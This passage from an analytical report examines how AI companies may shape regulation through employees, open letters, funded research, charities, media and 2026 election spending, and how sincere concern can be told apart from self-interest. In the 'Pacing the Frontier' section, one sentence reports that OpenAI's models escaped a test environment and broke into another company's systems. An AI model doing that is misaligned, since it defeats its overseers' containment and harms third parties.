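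*Turning Americans into Employee Voters*, by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, used a national telephone survey to estimate that about one in four American employees, or 29 to 39 million people, had at some point heard from their managers about voting, candidates or political issues. For comparison, about 100 million Americans reported hearing from a political party about the 2012 election. Most employers do not contact their workers about politics all the time, and only about 5 percent of workers reported such contact in survey data from 2015. Hertel-Fernandez also wrote in The American Prospect that 46 percent of the employers he surveyed said they engaged their workers in politics.

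The requests seem to work. In the abstract of a later article, reprinted by Election Law Blog, Hertel-Fernandez reports that employers' requests made workers much more likely to say they had taken part in politics around the 2014 election. The requests were about as effective as those from unions and parties, and worked best when employers warned of job losses. In a survey reported by the union IBEW Local 3, 15 percent of workers said their company's message had made them more likely to vote for its preferred candidate, and the same share said they had written to lawmakers in support of its position.

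These figures are self-reported, and Hertel-Fernandez cautions that they do not prove the messages caused the behaviour. Some of the workers who wrote to lawmakers may have agreed with their employer anyway. It is also unclear how far the results apply to AI companies. A leading AI researcher can find another job within days, so a threat of dismissal would probably not frighten her. The company may not need to threaten her, since her shares already give her a reason to care about its fortunes.

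A worker's letter to a lawmaker can look the same whether she wrote it because she was worried, because her manager asked her to, or both. Evidence that can help distinguish these cases includes internal messages asking staff to write, identical wording across letters, and managers keeping track of who took part.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. Since no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not yet call for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across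 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count from the first evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce. By that estimate, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because the count of signers included people who worked elsewhere in Google. Willison (2026) put the total number of signers at 1,324 a few days later.

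These percentages are not a reliable measure of how worried each company's staff are, because employees who did not sign may have disagreed, not seen the letter, or not wanted to appear on a public list. Anthropic's higher share could mean that worried people choose to work there, that working there makes people worried, or that signing is easier when the chief executive has signed too.

The staff had help with the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Altman's remark shows that OpenAI was content with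 what its employees were asking for, but not that anyone told them to sign.

The signers' comments also sounded unscripted. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would design the arrangements themselves before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

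Whether the companies would gain from the letter's proposal depends on details the signers left open. If every developer had to slow down by the same proportion, the leaders would keep their lead and could spend less on the race. If only the most advanced models had to wait, followers would catch up. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust problems. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and a slowdown could look like such an agreement. But a government that required the slowdown might also be preventing a disaster. The proposal is far too vague to tell whether it would serve the public or the companies.

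Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, criticised the letter from the other direction. Mowshowitz quotes him calling it soft because the signers wrote of "emerging risks" and not plainly of the destruction of civilisation. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and allowed so many people to sign. A vague letter also suits a wider range of company interests, so the companies' endorsement is less informative about their intentions.

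### Money and jobs outside the company

Employees' influence can last longer than their jobs, especially if their shares have made them rich. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had promised to match their donations. These pledges are to charity in general, so they do not show how much will reach groups that work on AI safety or policy. But even a small part of this money could pay for many researchers and advocates.

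Staff at AI companies do not all fund the same side, so it would be a mistake to treat everything funded by AI wealth as one campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the early backers of Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI.

A sincere donation can still involve a financial conflict of interest. Suppose an employee gives $5 million to a group that campaigns for licensing and keeps another $5 million in her company's shares. If licensing shuts out the company's rivals, her shares gain value. If she gives shares to a charity that keeps them, the charity acquires the same financial interest. A foundation with $500 million in one company's shares would lose $50 million if a new rule lowered their price by 10 percent. It can avoid most of this conflict by selling the shares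 promptly and investing the money elsewhere.

Grantees may also hesitate to criticise the company that made their donors rich, even if no donor asks them to hold back. The best evidence on this would be their record. If a group mostly funded by one company's staff has opposed that company on matters that would cost it money, the donors probably do not control what it publishes. There is more reason for suspicion if the group has criticised only the company's rivals.

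Former employees also take jobs at think tanks and research groups, where officials may regard them as independent experts. Some leave their companies to become independent. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there, and that people were right to question policy ideas from industry. As with officials who move between government and industry, a change of job alone does not show whose interests a person serves. An expert who testifies about AI policy should at least disclose whether she still holds shares in a company the policy would affect.

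### Employees as a restraint

Many employees of AI companies may have joined because they were already worried about AI and thought they could make it safer from within. In that case, their concern did not come from the company or the salary. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, for example, wrote when signing "Pacing the Frontier" that he had dedicated his career to making advanced AI safe.

Employees can also put pressure on their own companies through letters and resignations. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned in protest. Google decided not to renew the contract. In early 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their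 employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place.

But an employee who opposes her company is not necessarily speaking for the public. Ahlawat and colleagues found that the ethics staff they interviewed had the most success when they could point to regulation, and they suggest that future rules might let such staff do more. Safety and ethics staff may therefore gain influence, bigger budgets and better careers from a rule that costs their employer money. This gives them a personal stake in the rule, though they may still be right to support it.

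### What would tell the two readings apart

Staff opinions are most informative when they conflict with the company's interests. If a workforce is split equally between engineers who think independently and engineers who follow the company, and 60 percent of the independents and 50 percent of the followers would sign a letter their employer endorses, a signature is almost no evidence that the signer thinks independently. If 20 percent of the independents but only 2 percent of the followers would sign a letter against a contract their employer wants, about ten of every eleven signatures come from independents. By this standard, "We Will Not Be Divided" is better evidence of independent opinion than "Pacing the Frontier".

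Another check is whether people who have left and hold no shares are as worried as their former colleagues. If they are, current pay cannot be the whole explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, has continued to warn about the race to build more powerful AI, and Mowshowitz reports that "Pacing the Frontier" made him more optimistic. Kokotajlo's warnings are hard to explain by greed, because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares.

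One case is not conclusive, however, because people who leave a company are not a random sample of its employees. Some leave because they disagree with the company, and those who agree with it may have no reason to speak publicly. Leaving a role may also not remove the bias that came with it. Spamann (2024) notes that in experiments the bias persisted after people had left their assigned roles and no longer had a motive to favour one side. A former employee who no longer owns shares might therefore still hold an opinion she formed while she owned them. And if a former employee confirms that AI is dangerous, that does not show that the bill her old company supports is a good one.

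What people wrote before they were hired avoids some of these problems. Many AI researchers published papers or blog posts about AI's risks long before they joined a company. If someone supported strict licensing as a student and still supports it as an employee with shares, selection explains her view better than pay does. If she switched soon after joining to a view that suited her employer, motivated reasoning becomes more likely. She may also have learned something at the company that outsiders don't know, so it is worth asking her what changed her mind.

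A company can appear united because employees who disagree keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs or shares, so silence is weak evidence of agreement. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes a 2024 open letter in which former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a first-day copy of the Pacing the Frontier letter's list of signers, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 withheld their names, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. Some may have feared their managers or hostile strangers, while others may have just wanted privacy.

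An investigator can learn more from the contracts employees sign when they leave and from what happened to people who complained. The subject of the complaint also matters, because a company might welcome employees who warn that AI in general is dangerous, especially if the company favours regulation, and still punish an employee who reveals that its own safety tests were inadequate.

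## How companies influence research, the media and public opinion

An official who trusts neither a company's lobbyists nor its engineers may turn to people and groups with no obvious connection to it, such as professors, charities, journalists or the voters who write to her. Companies try to influence them too. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) calls this epistemic capture and divides it into academic capture, which affects research, and media capture, which affects news and public debate.

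Influencing public opinion can also undermine the standard for judging capture. If the public interest means what citizens have repeatedly voted for, a company that changes what citizens want can make its preferred policy fully meet that standard. An investigator therefore has to ask how people formed their views as well as what those views are.

### Research that depends on companies

Companies pay for university posts, doctoral programmes, grants and conferences. This funding can produce results that help a company even when every researcher is honest. Suppose a company pays for 20 honest studies of a tutoring app that does nothing for pupils, and each study has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a benefit. The chance that at least one finds a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the company publishes only that study, readers will form a false belief about the app even if every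 sentence in the study is accurate.

AI companies also control data and tools that researchers need. A professor who dislikes the terms of a grant can apply elsewhere, but to find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, she may need records that only its developer has. The developer can refuse to share them, or give them to someone whose question it prefers. Birhane and colleagues quote Meredith Whittaker, who wrote in 2021 that large technology companies "make the water in which AI research swims", because they own the computing power, data and software. They also cite Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who in 2025 listed selective publication, biased study design and obstruction of independent research among the ways AI companies skew findings.

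Dependence on companies does not prove that a particular study is biased. Large technology companies sponsor FAccT, a leading conference on the harms of algorithms, and employ many of its participants. Yet FAccT accepted the paper by Birhane and colleagues, which calls on policymakers to treat the AI industry's influence as an emergency. It is harder to measure how much research was never done because the data were unavailable.

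### Charities that write to regulators

The best evidence on indirect influence concerns charitable grants. When a US agency invites comments on a rule, a company's argument is more convincing if a charity with different interests makes it too. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by the foundations of large American companies. It covered 16,008 comments from 892 companies and 52,488 from 11,002 nonprofits that had received at least one grant from these foundations.

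Bertrand and colleagues found that a nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had donated to it in the preceding year. Some companies and nonprofits always care about the same subjects, which could produce this pattern without any influence, so the researchers compared each pair with itself at different times. The link to recent donations remained.

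A nonprofit's comment also resembled a company's more closely in the year after the company donated to it than at other times. Bertrand and colleagues checked that the nonprofit and the company were not using similar words to express opposite opinions. The agency's explanation of its final rule was also closer to the company's comment, and more likely to cite the company, when a recent grantee had commented too.

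Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may give money to nonprofits that already agree with them. They think the second is less likely to be the full explanation, because a company would have to time its gifts precisely to moments when a grantee happened to agree.

A company's grants can mislead an agency even if they go only to charities that already agreed with the company. Suppose 15 of 50 charities agree with the company about a proposed rule and the other 35 disagree. If each has a one in five chance of being able to afford the staff time to comment, the agency can expect three comments on the company's side and seven against. If the company pays for all 15 of its allies to comment, the agency can expect 15 comments on the company's side and still only seven against. No charity has changed its mind, but an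 official who doesn't know about the grants will think that most charities support the company.

The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, which then went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". A Monsanto executive, writing in a leaked email about groups that would defend the company's weedkiller Roundup, said the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

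These practices are fairly common but far from universal. About 10 percent of the average company's comments were on rules that its recent grantees had also commented on. The average company's foundation gave 8 percent of its money to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as the company. In an earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is still 2.5 times what the companies' political action committees gave.

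The study cannot trace gifts that companies or executives make directly, and a donor who especially wanted to hide a gift would probably make it that way. A regulator who discusses a company's argument at length may also still reject it, so the third finding shows that the company got more attention, not necessarily a better result. Officials will struggle to check for these grants themselves, because Chicago Booth quotes the team as describing them as "virtually undetectable" without access to detailed data.

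### News, advertising and hired grassroots campaigns

Reporters need interviews, early access to products and explanations of the technology, and AI companies can supply all of these. A reporter who expects to keep needing a company's press office has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, much like an official who expects to meet the same lobbyist again.

Two studies cited by Birhane and colleagues suggest that companies dominate AI coverage. Tanner and Bryden (2023) examined 1,000 articles and found that none of the 25 most quoted people and organisations represented civil society. Barakat (2024) found that 67 percent of the quotes in the *New York Times*' AI coverage came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society groups. Journalists also tended to describe industry insiders as "experts" and civil society representatives as "sceptics".

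Counting quotes shows whom reporters talk to, but not whether their articles are favourable. An article about a lawsuit, for example, will usually quote the company's denial, even if the article is critical. Whether reporters call a source an "expert" or a "sceptic" is better evidence of how favourable an article is, because the label can influence whom readers believe.

Advertising lets a company reach the public without going through journalists. Meta, for example, ran a multimillion-dollar campaign that presented data centres as a boon to farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. Viewers can at least see that such a message comes from the company and take that into account.

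In a hired grassroots campaign, a company pays consultants to get members of the public to contact officials. The sociologist Edward Walker studied this industry in *Grassroots for Hire* (2014). The people who write letters are often real and sincere, and consultants look for people already likely to take part in politics. But the number of letters is a poor measure of public opinion. If a consultant contacts 200,000 people and 1 percent write to a legislator, she receives 2,000 letters. If the company doubles the budget, she may receive 4,000, although nobody's opinion has changed.

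The AI industry has campaigns of this kind. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's campaign finance tracker, the nonprofit Build American AI organises "grassroots" opposition to stricter AI regulation and presents it as broad public support. The nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors.

### What Birhane and colleagues counted

Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to map these methods in AI policy. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories, then looked for them in 100 news articles. They tested the list on 25 of these, picked at random from another set of 100 that researchers had collected in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

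They found 249 instances, 79 in the first set and 170 in the Reuters articles. The table gives examples from each category, with a judgement about what a report of such conduct does not prove.

| Category | Examples | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying, private meetings, donations, economic threats | That officials changed course |
| Conflicting involvement | Revolving door, officials' shareholdings | That the official favoured the company |
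| Market influence | Writing industry standards, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy | That the public lost |
| Elusion of law | Ignoring or misreading laws, retaliation, bribery | That the company changed the law or its enforcement, as well as breaking it |
| Discourse and epistemic influence | Funded research, publicity campaigns, hype, playing down harms | That the claims were misleading and that they affected policy |

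The most frequent categories were "discourse and epistemic influence" and "elusion of law". Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied this conduct, and 49 of the articles contained at least one. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 percent of all articles and complaints about "red tape" in 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in the AI race, came next, followed by competitiveness at 12 percent. Articles that mentioned competitiveness often also reported that a government had adopted the industry's framing.

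The count depended heavily on judgement. Two members of the team read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on at least one mechanism in another 44, and on none in 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance they could not agree on. Such discussion can correct oversights, but it does not show that another team would get similar numbers.

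The results also depended on which articles were analyzed. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected themselves and 3 percent of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the researchers' articles and 5 percent of the Reuters articles. The number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three in early 2025, which could mean that companies used more of them or that reporters wrote more about them.

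Most importantly, an instance is not a proven case of capture. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs and that their results cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, most of the 249 instances would count as possible evidence that the industry acted, but not as proof that it harmed the public or affected policy. The count is therefore far from enough to support the conclusion that policymakers face an emergency.

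An argument can also suit a company and be true. After Europe's privacy law took effect, the number of new apps fell by almost half, so "regulation stifles innovation" was at least partly right in that case. All 11 recurring arguments that Birhane and colleagues identified are reasons to regulate less, to wait, or to let companies regulate themselves. The study is therefore much more useful for detecting corrosive capture than for detecting companies that exaggerate a danger to get rules against their rivals.

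### Spending on the 2026 elections

AI companies, their investors and their staff also tried to influence who would write the rules. Most of their money for the November 2026 congressional elections went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. Two networks with opposite aims attracted the most attention.

Leading the Future began in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI. Both arguments are among those Birhane and colleagues recorded. Public First started a few months later to counter it. The table combines figures from Citation Needed, Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), and the pages on Public First's committees in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and *Defending Our Values PAC*.

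| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one federal framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent nonprofit, Public First Action; Anthropic staff, over $3 million to the super PACs |
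| Spent on federal races | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest bet | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that nobody use it to influence federal elections. Anthropic's staff gave to the super PACs separately, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Public First Action told Axios that it had raised $80 million in total by June (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so Anthropic's gift was about a quarter of the money.

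Using Transformer's data, Gage (2026) calculates in *The AI Factions* that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6. Groups that wanted stronger safeguards or campaigned against the industry spent $44.4 million of this, and pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million. White's tracker gives a total of $79 million and a higher figure for Leading the Future, which would narrow the gap between the two sides.

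Both totals are incomplete. They exclude the more than $20 million that had gone into state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). They also exclude nonprofits' campaigns about AI policy in general, because the totals count only spending for or against candidates. These campaigns are aimed most directly at public opinion, and spending on them is the hardest to track. It is therefore unclear which side spent more overall.

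Both networks lost their largest bets or gained little from them. Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June despite Public First's $15 million. Leading the Future had opposed him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive race was the $5.2 million it spent on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost.

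The networks' overall win rates are higher, but a super PAC can achieve a high win rate by choosing candidates who would have won anyway. During the primaries, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu posted a count in which candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of 26 decided races, and those backed by Public First had won 10 of 11. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future was modelled. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI groups were similarly cautious in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

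Backing a sure winner may still earn that candidate's gratitude, and attacking one candidate may frighten others. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that losing so many competitive races has weakened it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Much of the money paid for advertisements that did not try to persuade anyone about AI. Researchers who had collected more than 175 advertisements by August found that most did not discuss it. Fortune (2026) reported that advertisements funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries in the Illinois primaries only occasionally alluded to those industries and were instead about opposing President Trump. Such advertisements might help to elect a friendly politician, but they give voters no reason to change their minds about AI regulation.

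On November 4, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats' victory had made strong AI legislation much more likely. If so, Leading the Future tried to move policy and failed. Public First may get more of what it wanted, but it can't take much credit on this evidence, because Hashim also thought that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

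### What moves public opinion on AI?

Public opinion had turned against parts of the industry by the time of the election. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. These results suggest that companies cannot always buy the public opinion they want, but they do not show what changed people's minds.

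AI companies' own warnings may have alarmed the public. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". If he is right, companies' promises to investors that their products will replace workers may have alarmed the public too, since workers also hear those promises.

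However, many of the concerns in surveys are not about catastrophe. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,000 responses in which 68 percent highlighted risks to privacy and civil rights, and a British survey in which 72 percent said stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. They also cite a Pew survey in which 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable with AI in their own health care. Pew published it in February 2023, three months before the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement comparing AI's dangers to those of pandemics and nuclear war, so the statement cannot have caused that discomfort.

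Experience could matter more than advertising. People who voted on a data centre were often voting on their own electricity bills, water or view, which they knew about without hearing from a company. But local ballot measures are not a random sample of opinion, because they tend to happen where somebody already objects strongly enough to organise a vote. Meta's advertisements may also have made people friendlier towards data centres than they would otherwise have been, even if the industry lost nearly every vote.

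None of these figures can separate the effects of warnings, optimism and experience. The surveys asked different questions in different years, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres. Voters who named them as a major factor might have voted the same way without them, which would explain how 56 percent could name them in an election that Hashim did not think AI had decided. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would not separate these effects either, because people who like AI are more likely to use it.

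An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a company's warning, read its promises, use its product for a month, or do none of these, and then survey them all several weeks later. The survey would need to ask about specific rules, because someone frightened by a warning might want mandatory licences for all developers, a ban on data centres, or no AI at all. The companies that issue warnings would profit from some of these policies and lose a great deal from others.

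### Telling persuasion from deception

Companies have the same right as unions, charities and churches to try to change people's minds, and their arguments are sometimes correct. If a company openly publishes good evidence that a rule would do more harm than good, and voters agree, democracy has worked as it should. If every successful publicity campaign counted as capture, the campaigns for clean air and safer cars would count too. A more useful test is whether the company let its audience judge the message fairly.

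Hidden sponsorship is a bad sign, because people discount what an interested party tells them only if they know who is paying. Both sides of the AI dispute have a problem with disclosure. On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center asked the Federal Election Commission to investigate two super PACs in the Leading the Future network, alleging that they had used shell companies to conceal whom they paid (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The complaint does not concern the network's largest donors, who are public.

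Public First discloses less about where its money came from. Transformer's records show that Public First Action had given about $24 million to its three super PACs by the end of September. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the nonprofit's only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic, whose gift was not for federal elections. So the public does not know who supplied most of the network's election money. Even with that restriction, Anthropic's gift can free up money for elections. If a group wants to spend $20 million on general campaigning and $20 million on elections, a donor who pays for the campaigning frees everyone else's money for elections.

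Donors may want privacy for ordinary reasons, such as fear of harassment, so secrecy does not prove that a company is behind the money. Disclosure in a public filing may not help much, because a viewer who sees that Think Big or Jobs and Democracy PAC paid for an advertisement would need to look the name up to learn that it was connected to AI.

Suppressed findings are harder to discover from outside. An investigator can ask a company for a list of every study it started and compare the list with what it published. She can also check whether its research contracts let it delay or block publication, and whether it gives data to critics on the same terms as to supporters. A company may have good reasons to withhold some results, for instance if they would help someone build a weapon, but a regulator could reasonably expect to see them in confidence. Security is a poor explanation if the company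 withholds only the results that would hurt sales.

The most damaging evidence against a company is a public claim that its own research contradicts. Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, while an internal study of 10,000 conversations found that it encouraged self-harm in 200 of them. Dates matter, because the company may have made the claim before it had the results. The quality of the research matters too, since a large company will usually have at least one employee who has written a memo disagreeing with its position. But if managers read a sound study and kept making the claim, they could no longer say they had honestly persuaded themselves it was true. The same test applies to a company that publicly warns of a danger its own researchers have looked for and failed to find.

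## How to tell sincere concern from self-interest

A company can sincerely believe its warning about a danger and still make money from the rule it proposes. In the invented cheese case, suppose the owner of the largest dairy lobbied for the $200,000 monitoring system because her own cheese once made several children ill. If the $5,000 test kit would have worked as well, she has sincerely backed a rule that ruins small dairies without making anyone safer than the kit would. If instead she only wants the small dairies gone, but the kit misses one contaminated batch in ten, her cynical lobbying still prevents a lot of illness.

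Knowing who profits from a rule doesn't establish why a company wanted it. A company is sincere about a rule if it would still support the rule without the commercial benefit. Nobody can observe this directly, so an investigator has to find situations in which concern for the public and concern for profit would lead the company to do different things, and then see what it did.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

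*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the best-known account of how the two motives combine. In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit. People from the affected industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and some were afraid that the economists would get the rules removed.

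Yandle concluded that regulators were trying to minimise their own burdens, such as the risk of making mistakes, the work of enforcement and trouble with legislators, while industries wanted protection from competition and new technology. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content because a Sunday closing law is easy to administer.

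Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. The Baptists also help monitor enforcement, which saves the bootleggers work.

Bootleggers and Baptists want different things from the details of a law. Baptists might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition, not less drinking. An investigator might not be able to tell the two groups apart from their speeches alone, but could do so from their amendments to the bill.

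Yandle remarked that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere, which should make us cautious about applying it. Every regulation has winners, as Noll pointed out, and most have some idealistic supporters, so almost any law will seem to fit. Finding both groups behind a bill does not show that it would have failed without the bootleggers, or that it is bad.

The theory is also harder to apply when one company is both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Yandle described "bootleggers" who "show up in Baptist costumes", such as corn growers who defended an ethanol subsidy by pointing to its climate benefits. The word "costumes" implies pretence, but a company can really be both if its managers believe in the rule and its shareholders will profit from it. An investigator then has no separate group of Baptists whose demands she could compare with the company's, so she has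 to find out what the company does when its moral and commercial aims conflict.

### Costly signals

Companies know that critics suspect them, and some try to prove their good faith. To do so, they need a costly signal, an act that reveals a company's motive because a company without that motive would not gain from it. Saying "we are sincere" cannot prove good faith, because an insincere company would say it too. The economist Michael Spence analysed such signals in the 1970s, and the political scientist James Fearon later applied the idea to threats between states.

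A signal separates sincere companies from insincere ones completely if

insincere company's gain from the act < cost of the act ≤ sincere company's gain from the act

A sincere company's gain from an act includes the value it puts on the benefit to the public. If the act costs less than an insincere company would gain, both kinds of company will perform it, and we can't use it to tell them apart. If the cost exceeds even the sincere company's gain, neither will, so a company that refuses to bankrupt itself for its principles may still hold them.

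The cost of a political position depends on how likely it is to change the outcome, and an outsider can easily overestimate that cost. In the earlier worked example, a large company gained $70 million a year from a rule that applied to everyone and lost $30 million a year if the legislature exempted small companies. If the company's support for the exemption decides the matter, that support costs it $100 million a year, and an insincere company would need a very large gain elsewhere to make it worthwhile. But if its support raises the exemption's chances by only 10 percentage points, the expected cost is $10 million a year, which an insincere company would pay for $15 million worth of good publicity.

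*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts signals into four types, by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four types to AI in 2023. The examples below are adapted to a company that wants officials to believe it cares about safety.

| Type of cost | When the company pays | Example | How an insincere company could use it |
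|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Building a laboratory to test its models | Recover the cost by using the laboratory for product development |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | Promising in public to test every model before release | Break the promise where nobody can see |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Agreeing to pay outside auditors for ten years | Stop paying after two |
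| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Depositing money that it gets back after passing an audit | Choose an easy audit |

Quek also ran experiments on how people respond to these signals in international relations. High costs made all four types more credible. With low costs, only the reducible type was more credible than a signal that cost nothing. So people do seem to discount low-cost signals. But the experiments measured whether observers believed the signal, and observers can be wrong about a company's costs. CSET warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments or companies in other sectors.

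Seven tests can help an investigator to judge a company's motives. Some are costly signals in the strict sense, and others provide weaker evidence.

### The belief predates the interest

Writing by a company's founders from before they had a stake, or by its employees from before they were hired, is useful because profit cannot have caused the original belief. Old articles and emails are also hard to fake.

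It helps to check exactly what the founders believed. A founder who wrote in 2012 that a technology was dangerous did not thereby endorse the licensing bill that her company supports today. She may sincerely believe in the danger but support the bill because it benefits her company. She may also still hold that belief because her shares give her a reason not to look hard at the evidence against it.

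Being the first to propose a policy is weaker evidence of sincere support than it seems. The sociologist Walter Korpi suggested we can assume that those who initiate a policy really favour it, but *The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012), a study of how American business responded to public health insurance, gives counterexamples. In 1960 the American Medical Association and business groups helped lead the campaign for a modest programme of medical aid for poor elderly people, hoping it would reduce demand for Medicare, the much larger programme they opposed.

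### The rule binds its proponent more than its rivals

A company that supports a rule is very unlikely to be seeking protection from competition if the rule would hurt it and help its rivals. Outsiders can therefore test a company's motive by working out who would gain from the rule, without seeing private documents.

But the company may support a costly bill only to avoid a costlier one. Broockman cites the pharmaceutical companies that supported the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in return for concessions, although many of them appear to have preferred no act. Such support is self-interested, even though no rival suffers.

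The wording of a rule can also make it look more burdensome for its proponent than it is, because the burden depends on what each company would have to change to comply. A law might require the largest companies to employ 50 safety engineers and everyone else to employ five. If the largest company already employs 80, the law costs it nothing, while a rival with none has to hire five.

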